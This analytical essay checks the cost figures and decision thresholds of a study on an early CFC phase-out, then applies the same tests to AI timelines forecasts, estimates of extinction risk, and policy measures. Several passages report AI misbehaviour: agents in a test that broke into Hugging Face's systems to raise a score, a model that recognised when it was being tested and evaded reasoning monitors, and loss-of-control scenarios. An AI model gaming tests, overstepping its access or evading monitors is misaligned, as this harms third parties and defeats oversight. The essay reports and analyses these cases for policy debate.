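A table in the paper gives a discounted cost of $319 billion for the early phase-out and $256 billion for the historical one. The difference is $63 billion, or 25% of the historical cost, but the text gives it as about 13%.

These figures do not agree on any obvious reading. Even as a share of the larger total, the difference is 20%. For 13% to be right, the early phase-out would have to cost $289 billion, or the historical one $282 billion. Neither rounding nor the choice of base year can explain a gap of that size. Discounting both totals to a different year multiplies them by the same factor, so the percentage does not change.

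A different discount rate could explain why the increase is 13% in the text and 25% in the table. Paying a bill ten years earlier raises its present value by a factor of (1 + r)¹⁰, where r is the discount rate, so adding about one percentage point to r would take the increase from 13% to 25%. The text may describe a calculation with a slightly lower rate than the table's, or an earlier draft, but this is a guess. The table is the safer source because it gives both amounts, and 25% is the more cautious figure for anyone arguing that early action was cheap.

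The rate matters much more than this discrepancy. The next table uses two invented cases. In the first, the early programme costs the same each year as the later one but starts ten years sooner. In the second, it costs a fifth less each year because it exempts the most expensive uses.

| Discount rate | Extra cost, same yearly bill | Extra cost, bill one-fifth smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −20% |
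| 2% | +22% | −2% |
| 3% | +34% | +8% |
| 5% | +63% | +30% |
| 7% | +97% | +57% |

The zero in the first row is correct only if both programmes last equally long. If both ended on the same date, the early one would run ten years longer and so cost more, even without discounting.

Early action probably looks affordable largely because some CFC use is allowed to continue. With that allowance, the early programme costs slightly less than the late one at a discount rate of 2%. At 7%, a rate that American agencies have often used, it costs half as much again as the late one. Ha-Duong and colleagues call the additional cost moderate, which is fair for the figures they report but not at every discount rate in common use.

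The $63 billion is also the wrong price for an official deciding in 1978. It assumes that controls will prove necessary in the end, so that the only question is when to pay for them. An official also had to count the money that early action would waste if the chlorine theory failed. Suppose that research settles the question after ten years, that the early programme's costs are level and stop when the controls do, and that the discount rate is 4%. About a third of the $319 billion, or roughly $100 billion, falls in the first ten years. Acting early is then worthwhile if

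H > 63 + 100 × (1 − p)/p

where H is the harm of the ten-year wait in billions of dollars, and p is the probability that controls will prove necessary. At p = 0.5 the harm must exceed about $160 billion, and at p = 0.25 about $360 billion.

EPA's 1988 analysis gives a very rough idea of H. It estimated that the strictest option would reduce ozone loss by 49 percentage points and valued the cancers this would prevent among Americans at $3.5 trillion, or about $70 billion a point. At that rate, the cancers caused by a loss of 1% to 3% would be valued at $70 billion to $210 billion, not counting those in other countries. The amounts are in dollars of different years, and the extra loss would have come earlier than most of the loss EPA projected and then shrunk. Still, they suggest that, on the forecasts of the day, a worldwide phase-out starting in 1978 was a close decision for someone who doubted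 the theory, and a much easier one for someone who thought it more likely right than wrong. The ozone hole makes the case for a phase-out stronger, but officials could not have taken it into account at the time.

### Whether the world could have halved production by 1978

Halving production was technically feasible, since sprays accounted for more than half of CFC use in both the United States and the European Community, and Dutch manufacturers largely did without CFCs. If every large producing country had adopted something like the American ban, production would have fallen by nearly half without affecting refrigerators.

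It is much harder to believe that every country would have done so. Output of the two main gases fell by 26% between 1974 and 1982, so the scenario requires about twice the actual fall in half the time. The United States was responsible for about a third of world releases, and its ban removed nearly half of its consumption, which amounts to only about a sixth of the world total. The Community did not require a cut until 1980, and then required only a 30% cut in sprays. A worldwide limit would also have needed production figures from countries that did not report to the industry's survey.

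The politics of the 1980s give little reason to expect that an early cut would have led to a deeper one. In March 1985, governments at Vienna could agree on research but not on controls. British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later, and in September 1987 many of the same governments agreed to halve CFC production. The sequence suggests that a visible loss made agreement easier, but does not prove it, because production had started growing again in 1983 and DuPont had come to support a limit in 1986 without citing any measured loss. The American spray-can ban is the best evidence that a government could act on a calculation alone, but it covered one country and the uses where CFCs were cheapest to replace. There is no comparable evidence that dozens of countries would have accepted a second, deeper cut in the mid-1980s if the first had prevented an ozone hole from appearing.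 By then the Academy's forecast of ozone loss had dropped to 2–4%, and many legislatures would probably have concluded that the first cut was enough.

The 2 ppb ceiling also involves some hindsight, because the scenario's designers knew the level at which the trouble had started. An official in 1978 had no reason to prefer 2 ppb to 3 or 5, and might have accepted a level that was too high.

### Whether 2 ppb was a real threshold

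The scenario succeeds only if ozone loss stays small below the ceiling. NASA's yearly minimums fit a steep decline better than a sudden one. Before 1979, scientists had not observed ozone levels below 220 Dobson units anywhere. The Antarctic minimum was 194 units in 1979 and stayed in the 190s for several years, then fell to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. It first dropped below 100 in 1991 and reached 73 in 1994.

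Ozone fell by 49 units between 1982 and 1985 while chlorine rose by perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 ppb, so small differences in chlorine evidently mattered greatly in that range. But the 1979 minimum was already lower than any recorded before it. If chlorine had been held just under 2 ppb, some ozone might therefore still have been lost every spring, perhaps enough to bring it down to the levels of 1979 or 1980.

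Weather also makes the threshold less exact. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with a largest one-day extent of 22.9 million square kilometres, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). A year later, with almost the same amount of chlorine in the air, The Pulse of NH reported a maximum of 10.5 million square miles, or about 27 million square kilometres, the largest in a decade. The weather systems that normally disturb the polar vortex had been unusually weak, which left it larger and longer-lasting. In the alternative history, a very cold spring could likewise have produced a shallow hole at a chlorine level that was harmless in most years, though that would still have been a great improvement on 73 units.

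### Substitutes and the expectation of regulation

Unlike a spray-can ban, the second cut would have required new chemicals, because it would have covered foam, refrigeration and solvents. Companies sold few CFC substitutes for those uses in the early 1980s.

By 1980 DuPont had identified possible replacements for CFCs but had no customers for them. A replacement that cost more than the CFC it replaced could not sell unless regulation restricted the CFC, and regulation looked unlikely after the hostile hearings of July 1981. Greenpeace's allegation that DuPont suspended its research goes further than the company's own account, but both attribute the lack of progress to the absence of regulation. Because DuPont and one of its harshest critics agree on that explanation, it is probably right, whether or not DuPont suspended its research.

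DuPont's 1986 estimate of a five-year lead time for substitutes was about right, since HFC-134a, the chlorine-free gas that replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, reached the market in the early 1990s. If firms had expected from 1980 onwards that a second, worldwide cut was coming, the same five years would have ended in 1985, just in time for that cut.

But the calculation leaves no room for a substitute to fail. A toxicity test can rule out a promising compound after several years, and in 1988 DuPont still thought that a substitute for use in refrigeration was five years away. Governments would also have had to commit to the second cut before they knew what would replace the chemicals, because it was the threat of regulation that led companies to develop replacements. Letting countries keep a fifth of their use would have reduced that risk considerably, because they could have reserved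 that fifth for uses without a good substitute.

### Forecast costs and actual costs

An official in 1978 would have had only advance estimates of the costs, which the evidence suggests were too high. The costs in the 2003 study drew on later knowledge of how industry replaced CFCs.

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared American cost estimates published shortly before and after the Montreal Protocol with later CFC prices. When a cap makes CFCs scarce, firms that can do without them cheaply stop buying, and the price rises until the last remaining buyer is indifferent between paying it and switching. The difference between that price and the cost of production therefore measures the marginal cost of the cap. Hammitt found that estimates made before the agreement tended to exceed the costs implied by these prices.

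The finding deserves weight because he had helped to make such estimates at RAND, and because a market price is harder to dispute than a company's recollection of its expenses. It covers only marginal costs in the United States, and it provides little evidence of what consumers lost if a substitute worked less well.

Other rules have also cost less than predicted. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reviewed 25 environmental and workplace rules and found that advance estimates of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for 6. It often traced the errors to wrong estimates of how much pollution a rule would remove. A rule that removes less than planned costs less but also achieves less, so its benefits may have been overestimated too. That explanation fits CFCs poorly, since producers cut output by the agreed amounts and more.

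*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that a count of this kind does not prove that forecasters are biased. An unbiased forecast can still be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has a three-in-four chance of costing $80 million and a one-in-four chance of costing $160 million. The average is $100 million, and a forecaster who reports it will be too high in three cases out of four. If a government cut its estimates because of such a record, they could end up too low on average.

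Some advance estimates were very large. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost of the phase-out to American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. That one group of uses in one country would account for between 17% and 39% of the $256 billion that Ha-Duong and colleagues give for the whole historical phase-out. Both estimates could be right, but the upper end would leave surprisingly little for all other uses and countries. Lieberman, writing for the same institute in 1998, still described the costs as substantial. That was reasonable given a discounted total in the hundreds of billions, which is hard to call "minimal", the word he attributes to the Protocol's admirers.

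Overestimated costs strengthen the case for acting in 1978 rather than later. In the earlier illustration, with K at 10 and L at 40, the critical probability was 0.20. If the true cost of needless controls was half the estimate, it drops to 5/45, or 0.11. This correction applies only if officials could have expected the overestimate. Much of the saving came from substitutes and methods that firms developed once they had to, and in 1978 nobody had seen that happen with CFCs outside spray cans.

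### A world with no controls

Some simulations compare history with a world in which CFCs were never regulated. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated such a world by letting production of ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year. Their model linked chemistry, sunlight and air movement, so that a change in ozone could alter temperatures and winds, which then altered the ozone.

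The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe depletion near the poles lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero within about five years, because the air there had cooled enough for the kind of particle reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of sunburning ultraviolet light in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

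Forecasters in 1985 had treated 3% annual growth as the upper end of the likely range, so it was not an extreme assumption. Compounded at that rate, production would have reached ten times its 1987 level by 2065. In the simulation, production also continues for decades after the damage has become obvious. This makes the simulation useful for measuring what the chemicals could do, but a poor prediction of what governments would have allowed.

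In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used the actual weather of recent years. They found that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These results rely less on assumptions about distant growth in CFC use, so they are better evidence of what the agreement achieved in its first 25 years. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), by Paul Young and colleagues, included damage to plants. In its simulations of a world without the Protocol, stronger ultraviolet light stunted vegetation, and the extra carbon left in the air warmed the world by a further 0.5–1.0°C by the end of this century. The size of that effect depends on how strongly ultraviolet light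 slows plant growth, which experiments have measured only at much lower doses.

This evidence supports acting eventually, but it does not measure the harm caused by waiting from 1978 to 1987, because the government that waited did eventually act. That harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the government had acted in 1978. Comparing what happened with a world without controls measures the benefit of the Protocol instead, and using that figure for the harm of waiting gives an answer several times too large.

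By 2020, the simulation without controls had lost 17% of its ozone, while the actual loss has been a few percent. Even if controls in 1978 had prevented all of the actual loss, they would have saved only those few percentage points. The 1987 decision and its later amendments prevented the other dozen or more. People who favoured waiting could cite the simulation in their support, since governments avoided most of the damage despite starting late. But in the 2003 scenario, an earlier start also avoids the deep spring losses over Antarctica and the decades of recovery that followed.

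### When the ozone layer will recover

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP co-sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* reports that the executive summary of the 2026 edition is already out and that the full report will follow at the end of the year. Where the new edition gives different dates, they replace those given here.

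In 2025, American government scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover around the late 2060s; in 2026, they expected it to recover by the 2070s. IT-Online reports that the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole since peaking around 2000. If it keeps falling at the same average rate, it will reach that level in about 2075, so either date is plausible.

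A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone by the measure WMO (2026) uses, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Recovery was still incomplete after that small hole, and the large hole of 2026 did not reverse it. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 million to 2 million square miles (10% to 19%) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

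Continuing emissions are a more serious threat to the schedule. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's findings that about 3.6% escapes and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 instead of declining. Together these figures imply emissions about 19 times the leakage assumed for the amount used in 2000.

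At current rates, the leakage would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073. That is probably when chlorine and bromine would return to their 1980 levels. WMO's earlier date of 2040 for the same regions is for ozone itself, which can recover sooner because rising carbon dioxide slows its destruction. On either measure, the exemption adds years to a recovery that would have been largely unnecessary with the early phase-out in the 2003 scenario.

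## Applying the same tests to AI risk estimates

Officials deciding whether to control CFCs argued mainly over one number, the share of ozone that would eventually disappear. Governments deciding whether to restrict advanced AI face two kinds of estimate, which people often confuse. One is the date by which AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work. The other is the probability that such systems will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Prominent forecasters moved their dates by a year or more during 2026, and estimates of the probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

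### Forecasts of when capabilities will arrive

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems develop better successors so quickly that an "intelligence explosion" follows in 2027. By early 2026 Kokotajlo did not expect even a preliminary step, the "automated coder", until late 2029. An AI company reaches that step when it would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI ones.

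In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take humans. The AI Futures Project had assumed that this length doubles every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would have to manage, from three years to one.

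A rough calculation shows how much these inputs matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam (November 2026), put the best result on METR's chart in early 2026 at four hours, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. A working year of 2,000 hours is 500 times longer, or about nine doublings, which take three years at four months each. The old assumptions required ten and a half doublings of 5.5 months each, or nearly five years. The group's own model is more complicated, and its dates moved less.

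By August the group preferred a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Let u be the speed-up, so that u = 2 means programmers work twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple version in which u − 1 doubles every d months until u reaches 20. This takes d × log₂(19/(u − 1)) months from the current u. The table applies this formula, starting in August 2026, to three sets of inputs discussed in the update.

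| Speed-up in 2026 | Basis | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

The three-year spread comes entirely from disagreement about present conditions. The ozone forecasts had a similar weakness, because nobody had measured the amount of hydroxyl at the relevant height in the stratosphere.

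The largest revision came in November, after Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

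In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, by attributing to it 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They all now thought that, if nobody deliberately slowed development, 2027 would likely bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029.

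The surprise depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI's contribution is a factor of only 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3), close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues assumed for May 2026 in one calculation. At the high end, the factor is 2.6.

Evidence from other companies pointed to slower progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimated that models complete real research tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks (standard tests with answers that a computer can check) gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater.

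A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If performance on real tasks improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, the gap Naam reports would delay the forecast milestones by less than two years. His more important finding is that between June and October, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark extrapolations. If that continues, the milestones could be many years away, but the record covers only four months.

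In August, the group also began to assume in its forecasts that AI would progress as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention. Like the fixed release rate in a steady-state ozone forecast, this assumption makes later revisions easier to compare, but the resulting dates are not predictions of what people will allow. Some members had made the same assumption before August and others had given the matter little thought, so part of the earlier movement in the group's dates may not reflect new evidence about AI.

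### Estimates of how likely harm is

An earlier date for a powerful AI system leaves less time to prepare, but it does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely. A forecaster who thinks people can control such systems might expect no catastrophe whichever date is right.

The most careful attempt to estimate the danger is probably a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting political and economic events) tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the results. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts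 gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Kokotajlo's more recent figure is far higher. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, summarises an interview in which he gave about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as extinction. He separately gave about a 50% chance that AI superior to people in every field would exist by 2029. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake, because he did not limit the 70% to catastrophes before 2029.

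His figure is about 180 times the superforecasters' median. The comparison is loose, since he included other catastrophes and set no date, but the widest gap between official ozone forecasts was only about fivefold. The ozone revisions also had causes that chemists could identify and check. The essay reports that forecasters in the tournament mostly offered speculation instead of quantitative models, and few changed their minds.

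### Whether governments should act on such estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by reasoning from a trusted theory, or by showing a good record. They think all three methods fail here. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent, and no theory connects technical progress and government policy to a probability of extinction.

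They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The resulting probability is uncertain, but other people can examine every step.

A good forecasting record is limited evidence that someone estimates rare risks accurately, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises exaggerating them. In the essay's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit affects only 1% of the forecasts. Under a standard scoring rule, it changes the average score by something like 0.01², or 0.0001. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the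 number of forecasts, so an observer would need roughly 100 million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

They also argue that when a government limits people's freedom, it owes them reasons that reasonable people could not simply reject, and that a guess does not meet this standard. They would therefore reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

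Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is convincing, and it resembles the British scientists' objection in 1979 to the Academy's precise ozone forecast. But they also write that restricting development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is another uncertain judgement about the same future. A reader made this point in a comment under the essay, and asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as DuPont's Richard Ward did in the 1970s. A government can defend that default on principle, but it means there will be no restrictions for as long as the evidence stays unsettled.

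Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, and then an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what people intend. If a company used an unreliable one to build its successors, people might not be able to correct the result. On their timetable, a government that waited for proof would have about a year to act. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

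The case for a pause depends on the timetable being roughly right, but not on an exact probability of extinction. The group had revised that timetable sharply in a few days, and warned that its hurried modelling might contain errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision went in the right direction but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and advised against any plan that would fail if the decisive events came in 2027, or would fail if they came later.

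### What stays the same when the forecasts move

Some evidence about AI does not depend on any forecast. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given suitable tools and access, without a person guiding each step.

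Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its scripts. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular. These results hold whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2047.

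There has also been at least one serious incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones treats it as a prominent example of models putting a high test score ahead of their designers' wishes. The incident shows that this behaviour can cause trouble outside a laboratory, but not that AI systems would try to take control of a country.

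The ozone forecasts also had a stable part, the heavy loss predicted near 40 kilometres, but estimates of the total loss kept changing because the total was a sum of opposing effects. Estimates of the net harm from AI's cyber skills are likely to be unstable for the same reason. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them, so a small error about which side benefits more could change the sign of the total. An official can therefore be confident that models are getting better at finding flaws without knowing how much damage will follow.

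Measuring AI has a difficulty that measuring ozone did not, because a model can behave differently during a test and make a good result misleading. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising when it was being tested than of the previous model doing so. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

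### How well the mechanism is established

By 1975, scientists had confirmed all but two steps of the argument that CFC releases lead to ozone loss. There are several arguments for an AI catastrophe, and the evidence for their steps is much more uneven.

The simplest mechanism is misuse. A criminal obtains a model that can exploit security flaws and uses it to break into a hospital or a power company. Tests have shown that models have the necessary skill, and the only other requirement is a motive, which criminals already have. The mechanism is clear, but how often this would happen is uncertain.

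The argument about loss of control has more steps: AI speeds up AI research, that research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research further. At some point the systems become too capable for people to supervise, and they pursue aims that nobody intended. METR's report supports the beginning of this chain at Anthropic, and OpenAI's own research gives it weaker support. The Hugging Face attack shows unintended behaviour in a limited form, but no observation confirms the last steps.

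The feedback somewhat resembles chlorine catalysis, but a feedback loop can also fade out. Suppose, for illustration, that the next generation of models takes six months to develop and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. All the generations together then take at most 30 months (6/(1 − 0.8)), which amounts to an explosion. If each takes 110% as long, progress slows. An official cannot tell from a speed-up of 1.7 today which case applies, because that depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

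Chemists could settle the equivalent question for chlorine by measuring reaction rates, and any competent laboratory could repeat the measurements. For AI, most of the relevant data belong to companies. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of these obstacles from the published report.

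Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The two findings may be partly compatible, since computing power is only one input. The choice between them matters because progress that depends on spending will slow when investors cut funding, whereas a true feedback loop could continue without them.

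### What a delay could make irreversible

The clearest irreversible step in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can change its rules or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, tightened the restrictions on GPT-6.2 after its tests. Once a company has published the weights, other people can copy them, and no later law can recover every copy.

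Unlike CFCs, a published model file does not decay. Its danger may still fall, perhaps quickly, as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit and newer models make it obsolete. The danger might fall much more slowly for a model that could help make a biological weapon.

The option value of waiting favours restraint here, because a company that withholds a model's weights today can publish them next year, but cannot take them back once they are published. In the meantime, researchers and small firms who would have used the model lose a year of work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite restrictions on open models as a policy that would burden some people more than others, and they ask how a government could justify imposing that burden for a speculative risk. A limit on one unusually dangerous model would be easier to defend than a general ban on publishing weights.

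Secrecy may not stop the most capable systems from spreading. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too. Training such a system could therefore be hard to reverse even if its developer never meant to release it.

Because AI capabilities are growing, a short delay matters more than it did for CFCs. Waiting two years from 1980 to stop CFC releases would have left about 15% more of the two main gases in the air at the end of the wait. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Task length doesn't measure harm, and real performance appears to grow more slowly in Naam's data. Still, an official who postpones a decision on AI by two years should expect to face systems quite different from today's.

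### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

Researchers learn about AI much faster than anyone learned about ozone. Meteorologists might have needed an 11-year solar cycle to confirm ozone loss at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. OpenAI has published month-by-month results for its models' work on real tasks, and the AI Futures Project found within three months that one of its forecasts had apparently failed. Waiting six months could therefore produce useful evidence about how fast AI is improving.

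Waiting would probably not produce equally good evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. We can't tell from better benchmark scores whether people will be able to control a system much more capable than any yet built. An official who waits for the answer might not get it until someone builds such a system.

The value of waiting also depends on whether governments and the public see the results. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

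Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a real difficulty that ozone research did not have, because publishing a reaction rate did not help anyone make more CFCs.

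Confidential access for government scientists could reduce the conflict, since a regulator can examine data without publishing them. People who disagree about the danger have reason to support something like this. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried, wants concrete evidence that is better and far more plentiful. Naam, who thinks the alarming charts are wrong, calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and asks every company to match OpenAI's disclosures.

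### Cheap measures and automatic triggers

Under the threshold rule for CFCs, acting is the better choice when the harm from waiting is more than (1 − p)/p times the cost of needless controls, where p is the probability that controls will prove necessary. If an official took the tournament's 0.38% as p, the harm from waiting would have to be more than 262 times that cost. At 3% it would have to be more than 32 times the cost, and at 70% more than about 0.43 times.

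These ratios are only illustrative, because the chance of extinction by 2100 differs from the chance that a particular rule adopted now will prove necessary. L also counts only the harm that acting now would prevent, and many proposed rules would do nothing to stop a determined developer abroad. But the calculation shows why disagreement about p matters less for a cheap rule. A reporting requirement that costs little can pass the test at 0.38%, while a worldwide halt to development might fail at 3%.

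Someone could misuse this argument by treating the harm as infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite loss. If L were infinite, the rule would justify any control, including two that contradict each other. An official has to use finite values and estimate how much a specific measure would reduce the harm.

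Reporting is the cheapest measure. A government could require the largest developers to disclose serious incidents, the results of dangerous-capability tests and how much AI speeds up their own research. It could repeal the requirement if the information proved useless. In the meantime, the reports would improve later decisions about more expensive rules. A production freeze on CFCs could not have improved the science of ozone in the same way.

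Outside evaluation costs more, because evaluators need skilled staff and access to secret systems. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, but companies still decide whether to grant such access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors during the project. The co-author declined, and METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw. If evaluators need a company's permission, as bank examiners do not, they may hesitate to publish a conclusion that could end their access.

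A capability-triggered commitment specifies in advance what a developer will do once a model can do certain things, so nobody has to forecast when that will happen. The burdensome safeguards take effect when the capability appears, even if that is sooner than expected, and never take effect if it doesn't appear.

When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, its framework called for stronger safeguards. These limited GPT-6.2, which Infobae reports is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI also admitted that its restrictions hinder some legitimate research on software flaws. The company can relax those restrictions if they prove excessive, so they are much easier to reverse than a decision to publish weights.

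Such a trigger needs a clear test and someone other than the developer to apply it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said only that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. When a company writes the threshold, holds the evidence and decides whether it has crossed the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its judgement is justified or self-serving.

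One remedy is a deadline like the two-year limit that the Academy put on waiting in 1976. An AI rule could require stronger safeguards when a test shows a dangerous capability, or when the developer fails to show by a set date that the capability is absent. The deadline would matter more as tests become less reliable, because an unclear result would no longer leave the developer free to continue. It could also require needless safeguards for harmless models, so it would suit only the few most capable ones.

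### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials could compare a freeze on CFCs with a deeper cut by converting ozone loss into cases of skin cancer, but no similar conversion exists for AI. Extinction, a wave of break-ins and job losses can't be measured on one scale, and there is no agreed way to estimate the human harm from a model's ability to complete longer tasks. This makes any cost-benefit analysis of AI less reliable than EPA's analysis of CFCs, which already depended heavily on the discount rate.

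AI also offers larger benefits than hair spray, and the general controls that some people propose would cover medicine, science and software together. Mother Jones describes current models as superhuman at mathematics and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claims to have used the company's model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Such claims need checking, but even a sceptic has to count the discoveries that a long pause would postpone. The delay would be irreversible for patients who died before a new treatment arrived.

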